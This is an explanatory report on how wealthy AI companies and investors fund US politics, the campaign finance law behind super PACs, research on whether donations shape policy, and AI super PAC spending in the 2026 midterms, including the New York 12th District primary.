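# The political influence of wealthy technology donors on AI regulation, and the winner-takes-all race in AI

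## Frontier AI companies, their donors and the rules in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Training one of these models takes computing equipment worth billions of dollars, so few companies can do it. Those that succeed have made their founders and investors very rich.

Several of these people and companies now rank among the largest political donors in the United States. They are giving while Congress, state legislatures and the White House decide how far to restrict AI developers. Critics fear that the money makes officials less willing to act. Others answer that the donors disagree among themselves, or that political money buys less influence than people suppose.

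### The companies and their owners

As of December 2026, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) offer the public the strongest models. Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, compete with them. All five depend on suppliers, especially Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent much of their computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

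Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, but neither stake carries a vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. Lichtenberg compared this arrangement to those used by Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Amazon and Google still have influence over Anthropic because they rent it chips and resell its models. Sales through those two companies and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

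OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls the business. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% and Microsoft 27%, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. Both stakes are probably smaller now, because OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank anchored the round, and SoftBank led it with investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. In June OpenAI filed to list its shares.

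Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft each own part of two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta need outside backers less because they can pay for AI from their advertising profits. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, was the largest individual donor in the 2024 federal elections.

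The other big donors come from the same small circle. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and individuals had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Center names OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (OpenAI's chief executive and president), and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The Center campaigns for tighter limits on political money, and its total includes donors on opposing sides. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz finance a network that wants one light national standard in place of state AI laws, while Anthropic has paid for a rival effort to elect candidates who favour safety rules.

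The $180 million is a large sum for a single industry in a midterm year, but small relative to the wealth of the people involved. Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) that each Anthropic co-founder holds about 240 million shares. At the listing price of $83, each stake is worth roughly $20 billion, so the $180 million equals less than 1% of one co-founder's stake. The seven have promised to give most of their wealth away. AI donors could afford to spend more on politics than they do.

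### What governments could require

Restraint means any binding limit that a government puts on AI developers. A company's own safety promise does not count, because the company can withdraw it. From mildest to most severe, the main forms are:

1. Disclosure. Developers must publish or file information, such as how they check their models for danger and what accidents have occurred. They may still release whatever they like.
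2. Testing. Developers must run set tests for dangerous abilities (help with making a biological weapon, for example) or let outsiders run them.
3. Liability. People whom a model harms can sue its developer for damages. Nobody has to approve the model beforehand, but the eventual bill has no fixed ceiling.
4. Licensing. Developers need a government's permission before they train or sell a model above some threshold of capability, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine.
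5. A block on release. Officials forbid a particular model to reach the public, or order the company to withdraw it.
6. A pause. Developers must stop building more capable models altogether, for a fixed period or until they meet some condition.

The order is rough, because a licence granted to every applicant would trouble a company less than the threat of a ruinous lawsuit. A block also works poorly on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

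Companies are more willing to accept some of these limits than others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document that Anthropic prepared for investors and concluded that the company would take in outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the whole industry did. That condition amounts to a common rule that binds every competing developer. Governments are the obvious source of such a rule, so even a company that wants one has a reason to spend money on politics.

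States can pass their own AI laws, but Congress can override them with a national law on the same subject, which is called federal preemption. If Congress did this without setting comparable rules, AI companies would face less restraint than before, despite the new national law.

### How US law treats political money

US law distinguishes gifts to a candidate from money spent independently to support or oppose that candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress cap gifts because a donor might trade one for a favour. It rejected general caps on independent spending, where it saw less danger of such a trade. Corporations still could not use their own funds for ads urging a vote for or against a federal candidate.

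The Supreme Court struck down that rule on January 21, 2010, in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton during her first run for president and feared prosecution if it paid to show the film on cable shortly before the primaries. The Court held that independent spending, including by corporations, does not corrupt politicians or appear to. It kept the ban on corporate contributions to candidates and upheld disclosure requirements, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these laws.

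Two months later, a federal appeals court extended this reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow wanted to pool individuals' money for election ads, but the law capped each person's gifts to it at $5,000 a year. The judges struck down the cap, reasoning that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently. The trial court had disagreed. According to the FEC's account, it pointed to groups in the 2004 election that were nominally independent but close to the parties, and thought they were well placed to sell access to politicians. The debate over super PACs has centered on this disagreement ever since.

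The two rulings made super PACs possible. These political action committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. They must name their donors, but a donor can avoid being named by giving to a nonprofit, which then buys ads itself or passes the money on to a super PAC. The super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the public usually cannot trace the money further. Dark money is spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. The journalist Anna Massoglia traced almost $2 billion of it in the 2024 election, about twice the 2020 figure, in a Brennan Center study described by Common Dreams. The true total is probably higher, since Massoglia could count only spending that left some trace.

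Donors and companies can also seek influence in two ways that fall outside election law proper. They can give to a president-elect's inaugural committee, which pays for the ceremonies and parties and may accept gifts of any size, including from corporations. Earlier committees often set their own limits, but the Campaign Legal Center notes that Donald Trump abandoned this custom after winning the 2024 election. Companies may also spend as much as they like on lobbying. They or the firms they hire must register and report each quarter how much they spent, which issues they lobbied on, and which chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted, but they need not report which officials they met or what they asked for.

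The table sets these routes side by side. Its dollar limits come from the FEC's *Contribution limits* and apply to 2025 and 2026.

| Where the money goes | Who may give or spend | How much | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate's campaign | Individuals and PACs, but not corporations or unions | $3,500 per election from an individual, with the primary and the general election counting separately; $5,000 from most established PACs | Donors above $200, and all spending |
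| An ordinary PAC | Individuals and other PACs | $5,000 a year | Donors above $200, and all spending |
| A national party committee | Individuals and PACs, but not corporations or unions | $44,300 a year from an individual, plus $132,900 a year to each special account (for buildings, legal costs and conventions) | Donors above $200, and all spending |
| A super PAC | Individuals, corporations, unions and other groups | No limit | Donors above $200, though a donor may be a nonprofit with unnamed backers |
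| A politically active nonprofit | Individuals, corporations, unions and other groups | No limit | Spending on election ads, but usually not the donors |
| An inaugural committee | Individuals and corporations | No limit | Donors of $200 or more, within 90 days after the inauguration |
| Lobbying | Any company or group | No limit | Quarterly totals, issues, and the bodies lobbied |

Foreign nationals cannot legally give to campaigns, parties, super PACs or inaugural committees, so an overseas investor such as MGX cannot donate to them directly, no matter how large its stake in an AI company.

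On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court loosened the law again in *NRSC v. FEC*, striking down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The law firm Covington expects the parties to gain influence in campaigns as a result (*Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, 2026). The direct gain for a very rich donor is modest, because one person may give a total of only $132,900 a year to the main accounts of a party's three national committees, far less than a super PAC can accept in a single donation.

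The reasoning behind the decision may matter more. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now allows limits on political money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, meaning payment in exchange for an official act, or its appearance. It rejected "undue influence" as a ground. Most of the worry about AI donors concerns such influence, which comes from access, gratitude, or fear of a well-funded opponent, with no bargain that a prosecutor could prove. Congress cannot cap donations to prevent this influence, even if researchers show that it is real.

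### Two meanings of "winner takes all"

People often call the race between AI companies winner-takes-all, meaning that the leader gains most of the reward and a close second gains little, but they use the term for two different outcomes.

In the commercial version of the winner-takes-all race, one company ends up with most of the customers and revenue, as Google did in internet search. OpenAI has described how this might happen in AI: more computing power produces better models, which make better products, which earn the money for more computing power. OpenAI was seeking investors at the time, so it had good reason to make this cycle sound unstoppable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observed in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the main players had hardly changed in two years, but it listed six of them, which is a small, stable group rather than a single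 winner. A dominant company can also lose its position because of a better product or a court ruling.

In the more drastic, strategic version, one company or country gets so far ahead in capability that nobody can catch up, and the lead gives it power over everyone else. The usual explanation is that AI will take over AI research, so each model speeds up work on the next and a lead of a few months widens. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic makes this central to its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves AI. The warning shows what Anthropic believes, or at least what it tells investors, but not whether such a lead would last.

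Either outcome could occur without the other. A company could win most of the market while its rivals trailed by only a few weeks in capability. Another could gain a strategic lead with few customers by keeping its best model for its own use. The two outcomes also call for different policies. Antitrust law deals with companies that dominate a market, but nothing comparable exists for a developer that has moved ahead of its own government. AI companies also use the national form of the strategic argument politically, citing the race with China as a reason not to regulate them.

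### The chain to be examined

Political spending and the AI race may reinforce each other. AI makes a few companies and their owners wealthy, and they turn part of that wealth into political influence, which leads governments to restrain them less. With fewer restraints, they become more dominant and therefore wealthier.

This is a hypothesis, and it could fail at any step. Donors on opposite sides may cancel each other out. Light regulation may help small challengers as much as the leaders, and strict regulation may protect the leaders because they can best afford to comply. Dominance also doesn't guarantee profit. The AI Now Institute pointed out in 2025 that both OpenAI and Anthropic were losing billions of dollars a year. That objection has since weakened, because by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

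Whether donors' influence leads to weaker AI rules is the hardest part to observe. The Campaign Legal Center maintains that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for", but a legislator who votes against an AI bill may have opposed it long before any donor took an interest.

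## How political money changes what governments do

Companies give to politicians who already favour them, so a record of gifts followed by friendly votes cannot show that the gifts had any effect. Kalla and Broockman (2016) point out in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that donors may also give most to legislators who are inclined to resist them, in which case the money could change many votes and still appear to have no effect.

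Most early research compared donations with votes in Congress and found little evidence that donations changed them. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder surveyed this work in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). By Kalla and Broockman's count, over 75% of the studies in the survey were inconclusive or found the opposite of the expected effect. The survey's title refers to the old puzzle of why companies don't give far more if donations buy valuable favours. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) gives the example of American sugar producers, who earned over $1 billion from subsidies and import barriers in 1998, while their political committees gave only $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that donations buy little, and that people mostly give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

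That conclusion rests mainly on recorded votes and legally capped donations. Money can also affect policy before a bill reaches a vote, or without changing anyone's vote.

### Choosing who wins

The simplest way to use political money is to help elect candidates who already agree with the donor. By paying for advertising and canvassing, the donor improves those candidates' chances of winning without having to bargain with them or change their minds.

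Campaign spending is less effective in general elections than the size of campaign budgets suggests, because most voters follow their party. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero. Most of the experiments tested visits, calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about heavy television campaigns. Primaries are more promising for donors because the candidates share a party label, fewer people vote, and many voters know little about any of the candidates. In a safe district, the primary winner almost always takes the seat.

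Even then, the donor has won only one of the 435 seats in the House. The new member won't change the law unless they join the relevant committee or the vote is close.

### Buying access

Donors may get meetings with politicians even when they can't decide an election. Kalla and Broockman tested this in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal group that was campaigning for a bill to ban a chemical. The group emailed the offices of 191 House members from one party who had not yet sponsored the bill. It asked each to meet about a dozen local supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The group described the visitors as "local campaign donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest, but the requests were otherwise identical.

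Of the 64 offices that knew about the donations, 8 (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 3 of the other 127 (2.4%). Donors got only slightly more meetings overall (48% against 43%), but they met more senior people. Shared ideology cannot explain the gap, because offices were randomly assigned to learn of the donations or not. The numbers are small, though, and the difference in meetings with the members themselves (7.8% against 2.4%) falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

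The emails never claimed that the visitors had given money to that particular member. Legislators may respond to donors in general because they hope for a future gift, or want to stop it going to an opponent. Kalla and Broockman think large donors, who often hand over cheques in person, are unlikely to get less attention than these visitors did. That seems right, but nobody has run the experiment with a donor who can give $10 million.

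Getting a meeting also does not ensure a change in the law. Nine legislators signed on to the chemical bill during the study, the same share of each group, and Congress never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman say their results show little about legislative outcomes. The more certain harm is to other people, who lose the time that a chief of staff spends with donors.

### Threatening to pay an opponent

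Chamon and Kaplan offer a different explanation for why interest groups give less money than expected. They argue that a group can influence candidates by threatening to fund their opponents, so most of the money is never given. In older models, a group pays a candidate in return for support. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, the group's offer depends on both candidates in a race. The group may give money to a candidate who cooperates, but will give it to the opponent if the candidate refuses.

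Suppose that backing the group's policy costs a candidate some votes, and measure that support by the campaign money needed to win the votes back. In the simplest version of the model, the most support the group can extract is

S = T + G − H

where T is the largest sum it can give to one candidate, G is its actual gift to this candidate, and H is its gift to the opponent. A candidate who refuses loses G, and the opponent receives T instead of H.

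In Chamon and Kaplan's example, the group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and nothing to the weaker one, and threatens each with a $10,000 gift to their opponent. Each candidate provides support worth the threatened amount plus any gift they receive, minus any gift to their opponent. The stronger candidate therefore provides $12,000 worth (10,000 + 2,000 − 0) and the weaker one $8,000 worth (10,000 + 0 − 2,000), so the group gets $20,000 of support for $2,000. The threats alone would have brought in $10,000 from each, the same total. The gift only shifts support towards the candidate who is more likely to win, so its size is a poor measure of the group's influence.

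Chamon and Kaplan counted 11 sugar industry political committees with at least $10,000 in reserve, the most that each could give to oppose any one candidate. Together, the committees could threaten each House winner with $110,000, or $48 million across 435 races. That is 40 times what sugar committees actually gave to House candidates. The same reserve can back all these threats because the committees don't have to spend any of it when a threat works.

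The model predicts that groups will rarely give to both candidates in a close race, whereas older models, in which groups simply buy support, imply that they often should. In House elections from 1984 to 1990, committees that divided their money between the parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race. Even where the winner took 51% of the vote or less, only 7.4% of their money went to matching gifts on both sides. This fits the model but doesn't prove it, since a group that wants access to the eventual winner might also back one side. Chamon and Kaplan concede that explicit threats are hard to document. Their best example is the tobacco industry. As Democrats turned against it, their share of gifts from its committees fell from 49% in 1990 to 21% in 1998, while the committees' total giving almost quadrupled.

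Super PACs remove the cap on how much an interest group can threaten to spend. Chamon and Kaplan expected the 2010 court rulings to increase interest groups' influence, but they thought large groups might spend less because the threat alone would be enough.

A hypothetical case shows how far this could go and where it stops working. A fund has $50 million and announces that it will spend $10 million against each of the five legislators who have most openly defied it. Fifty legislators are considering a bill that the fund opposes. Each could face $10 million of hostile advertising, so the fund is making $500 million of threats with $50 million. Assume that such a campaign lowers a legislator's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points, and that each of the fifty would accept a loss of up to 3 points to support the bill. If several legislators defy the fund equally, it picks its five targets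 among them at random.

| Legislators who defy the fund | Chance that each becomes a target | Average loss in chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 10 points |
| 10 | 50% | 5 points |
| 16 | 31% | 3.1 points |
| 17 | 29% | 2.9 points |
| 50 | 10% | 1 point |

Defying the fund is worth the risk to them only if at least seventeen do it. So the same fifty people, with the same opinions, might all support the bill or all abandon it, depending on what each expects the others to do. If they abandon it, the fund spends nothing, and its disclosure reports show no sign of what happened.

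The fund's rule also makes it harder for legislators to stick together, because each can avoid being targeted by being slightly less defiant than the rest. A rival fund that promised to defend the five targets would shrink the 10-point loss and weaken the threat. The threat would also weaken if a few targets won anyway, which is one reason the 2026 election results matter beyond the seats at stake. Chamon and Kaplan's own model has only one interest group and leaves out primaries, where, they note, groups often punish incumbents.

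### Supplying drafts and expertise to allies

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explained why in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Legislators have small staffs and too little time to pursue all their goals. Lobbyists give them research, draft text and intelligence about how colleagues will vote, which lets friendly legislators do more on the lobbyist's issue. In this account, lobbying works like a grant of free labour that increases the work legislators do on an issue without changing their opinions.

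If lobbying works mainly by helping legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, comparing donations with votes will miss most of what it achieves. An ally would have voted the same way without help, but might never have written the bill or found the amendment that weakens someone else's. This kind of lobbying fails where a group has no allies, and is less effective when the other side's allies also get help.

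Companies also send information to federal agencies. Before making a rule, an agency must usually publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control of decisions by submitting more technical material than anyone else can. This would be one route to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they govern.

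*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in AI policy. The study used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

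Trade associations cited legal sources at over three times the rate of individual firms. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies speak from experience and leave the legal case to their associations. They also found that just 38 organisations, including ten businesses and thirteen civil society groups, produced 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work.

The study is good evidence against the idea that AI companies overwhelm regulators with references. It is weaker evidence about influence, because a count of citations does not measure how useful a comment is. A company's most valuable information may have no citation, such as test results from an unreleased model or an engineer's estimate of what a rule would cost. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any decision, and they note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional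 testimony.

Research on other subjects is mixed on whether comments matter. According to Tran and colleagues, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses disproportionately influence final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups but rejected their requests. In Love's view, agencies acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court.

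### Hiring former officials

Companies can also hire former officials, or people who know current ones. These hires know which aide is writing a bill, and legislators return their calls.

Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi tried to separate these personal ties from expertise in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). They used lobbyists' own campaign donations to identify which politicians each lobbyist was close to, then tracked which issues the lobbyists worked on when those politicians changed committees. Lobbyists tended to follow the politician to the new subject, whereas a lobbyist selling expertise in health, for example, would be expected to stay with health. The researchers also found some experts whom politicians of both parties listened to, but connections raised lobbyists' fees more consistently than expertise did.

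Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen measured what one such tie is worth in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012). Lobbyists who had once worked for a senator had their revenue fall by 24% as soon as that senator left office, although their knowledge of policy had not changed.

Both studies measure what clients will pay. Clients could be wrong about what they are getting, or they could be paying mainly to learn early what Congress is about to do. The 24% drop shows that this method is limited, since a connection loses much of its value when the politician retires or is voted out.

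### Whose preferences become policy

Other research examines who gets the policies they want, without tracing how they get them. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page analyzed 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy. They compared the opinions of people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income scale, added the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

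Average citizens' opinions predicted policy fairly well on their own, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page put average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. Many journalists went further and called the United States an oligarchy.

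Average and affluent citizens mostly want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group politicians are following. The correlation between the two groups' opinions was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015) tested Gilens and Page's method on artificial data in which average citizens had slightly more than half as much influence as the affluent. The method still estimated average citizens' influence at essentially zero in over a fifth of trials. Gilens and Page rejected this test, arguing that the artificial data did not resemble theirs.

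Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed on 89.6% of them. In the 185 disagreements, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a gap that chance could explain. But the government adopted 37% of the policy changes that only the affluent wanted, compared with 26% of those that only the middle wanted.

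In 2015 Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians served the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens's reply, *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, distinguishes getting what you want from having influence. If the middle class gets its way only when richer people happen to agree, it has no protection when they disagree.

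Enns made another, more technical criticism in 2026 in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens had drawn some of his best-known conclusions from policies on which income groups differed. Enns argues that this choice created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears when a researcher merges them. Policies that the affluent like more than the poor do pass more often at any given level of support. Merging them with policies that the poor like more can make the effect of poorer people's support disappear, even if it is present in both sets.

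In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the point about method but asked Enns whether it changed the political conclusion much. If policies pass more often when the affluent like them more, that still looks like an advantage. Enns doubts this, because the pattern holds even for policies that most affluent people oppose. The two agreed that people at the 90th percentile are comfortable professionals and that these surveys provide no information about the very rich, which matters more for the study of large donors.

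Elkjær and Klitgaard's *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. The studies suggest that policy reflects the preferences of the rich better than those of other people, but the results vary considerably. This may partly depend on who is in power. Grossmann's *Which groups win policy under each party?* discusses research in which different groups got their way under Democrats and Republicans. None of this work isolates the effect of donations. An affluent group could also do well because its members vote more, or because legislators come from the same background.

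### Where money matters most, and whether AI is such a case

Political scientists generally expect money to have the most influence on technical subjects that few voters follow and where there is no organised opposition. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) gives the best-known version of this argument. When the public takes little interest in an issue, officials rely on business for expertise and face no political consequences for doing so. When the issue becomes prominent, politicians have to worry about voters, and business loses much of its advantage.

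*Sleeping with the enemy?* (Espinosa, Galletta and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from another field. The study used over 10 million recorded contacts between lobbyists for foreign governments and American officials, along with speeches and donations. After an international event made a country unpopular, politicians with strong ties to it lost local donations and became less willing to praise it than colleagues with weak ties. Lobbyists for foreign governments attract public anger unusually easily, so an AI company might suffer less.

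Some parts of AI policy are more technical than others. Anyone can have a view on whether the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but very few people can judge which computing threshold should trigger a test or which failures a company must report. A donor who fails to stop a law can still get favorable thresholds and reporting rules written into it.

The evidence on public attention is mixed. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 58% worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried it would go too far. Both polls predate the 2026 campaign. They show that a legislator who votes to regulate AI is unlikely to offend most voters, but they did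 not measure how many people would vote against a legislator who blocks regulation, which is what a politician would weigh against a donor's $10 million.

AI meets the last condition least well, because the industry's critics are organised and some have money. Anthropic's spending on candidates who favour safety rules could weaken the threats of donors who oppose those rules, as the rival fund does in the example above. But this protects legislators only on questions where the donors disagree. If every large AI company opposed a rule, such as unlimited liability for the harm its models cause, legislators who supported the rule would have to find support elsewhere.

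## Election spending by AI companies and investors

AI companies and investors copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach to elections. Crypto super PACs spent about $130 million on the 2024 federal elections, mostly through a network called Fairshake, and in 2025 Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted. AI donors on opposing sides then set up two networks with the same design.

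### The Fairshake model

The super PAC Fairshake had nearly $200 million when the 2026 campaign began, and its largest donors are the crypto exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple, according to the Center for Political Accountability's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026).

Part of the fund supports friendly candidates in both parties who would probably win anyway. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, the technology writer Molly White (2026), who tracks this spending through FEC filings, counted 26 seats that had each drawn about $150,000 of crypto money. Sums like that rarely decide a race, but they reward loyalty and let the network advertise a high success rate, which it put at 91% for 2024.

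Fairshake uses much larger sums to defeat a few opponents. Its best-known target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Other legislators could take this as a warning even if Fairshake spent nothing on their races, which is how threats work in Chamon and Kaplan's iceberg model.

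Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million against him. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reported that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The network could claim a success rate of about 92%, although about half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates.

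### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the larger AI network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Greg and Anna Brockman are also among the biggest donors. Other backers include the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

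The network shares a strategist with Fairshake and divides its work by party in the same way. Its lead super PAC passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and to American Mission, which supports Republicans. The network also includes a dark money nonprofit, Build American AI. By July 2026 the three super PACs had spent $24.7 million on candidates, according to the tracker run by Citation Needed, White's newsletter. They spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $9.3 million supporting Republicans, and $8 million opposing Democrats, nearly all of it against Alex Bores of New York.

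Leading the Future wants a national standard to replace state AI laws, but its co-leader Josh Vlasto denies that it opposes state laws as such. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he pointed out that the network supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier AI developers.

### Public First and the condition on Anthropic's money

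Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. It also has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and Defending Our Values, led by the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. Both work alongside a nonprofit, Public First Action. The network supports stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws, though Carson would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive national law.

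Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the first gift could not pay for election ads, although many news outlets had assumed it would. Federal law bars government contractors from making political contributions, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether its gift complied. Anthropic (2026) stated when announcing the second gift that Public First Action may not use either donation to sway candidate elections at any level of government. Anthropic therefore pays for Public First's policy advocacy, but not directly for its campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million.

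Even with this condition, Anthropic's money can allow the nonprofit to spend more of other donors' money on elections. A nonprofit of this type must usually keep election work below half of its spending, so if it spends $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Some of the "education" also comes close to campaigning. Public First Action ran ads in which it told New Jersey voters that the state needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Because it didn't tell anyone how to vote, the ads do not necessarily count as political activity.

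When Public First's super PACs had reported $3.48 million of spending, Transformer judged that the group might be "a paper tiger" without Anthropic's money. By July they had spent $20.8 million, nearly as much as Leading the Future. Public First had copied Fairshake's party arms but had not adopted its habit of punishing opponents. Almost all of the $20.8 million supported candidates, and only $98,000 went on attacks.

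Most of Public First's donors are unknown. Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies, but Public First Action does not publish a list. Critics suspect that Anthropic supports rules that would help its own business. Besides disclosure, Anthropic wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That power would apply to Anthropic too, though Anthropic could afford to comply with the other rules more easily than a smaller rival could.

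### Meta's state committees and Elon Musk

Meta has concentrated on the states, where legislators have passed most of the existing AI rules. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker critical of the industry, lists four Meta committees. Forge the Future works on Texas state races and Making Our Tomorrow on Illinois. The other two, American Tech Excellence and META California, held $45 million and $20 million but were dormant when the tracker described them. Meta had spent only $1.9 million by then. State legislative races are much cheaper than congressional ones, so even a small part of the unspent money could matter in a primary.

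Elon Musk spent far more than either AI network. *Elon Musk spent $400M on Republican super PACs during midterms* (Wise, 2026) reports that he put $474 million into the midterms. That is six times what all the AI super PACs together spent on candidates. But most of it went to general Republican committees, and Musk has many interests besides AI, including government contracts. His spending is better evidence of how much one AI owner can afford to give than of a campaign about AI policy.

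### The New York primary

The two networks spent more against each other in the race for a Manhattan House seat, New York's 12th District, than in any other race. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination there.

Bores had wanted a stronger law than New York got. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to reduce the reporting duties and penalties before she signed the bill. Leading the Future supported the weaker law but, according to CNBC, still spent about $8 million opposing Bores, largely because of the stronger version he had originally pushed.

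Public First spent more defending Bores than his opponents spent against him. Stan put its spending at about $15 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the networks together spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, which implies that Public First spent closer to $13 million. The $21.3 million was about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all the primaries.

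Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had kept a prominent critic out of Congress, but the candidate who beat him was not an ally of the group.

A single race cannot show whether the attacks defeated Bores. His side outspent the attackers and still lost. His opponent held similar views on AI, so voters who cared about the issue had less reason to choose him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic of Leading the Future who said a backlash had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning, and who noted that the network did not celebrate his defeat. Vlasto responded that the network would continue backing candidates who support a national framework.

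The seat itself may have been a minor concern for the super PACs. Before the vote, White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates. But the race showed those candidates that writing a strict AI bill can bring at least $13 million of help and a national profile, as well as $8 million of attacks.

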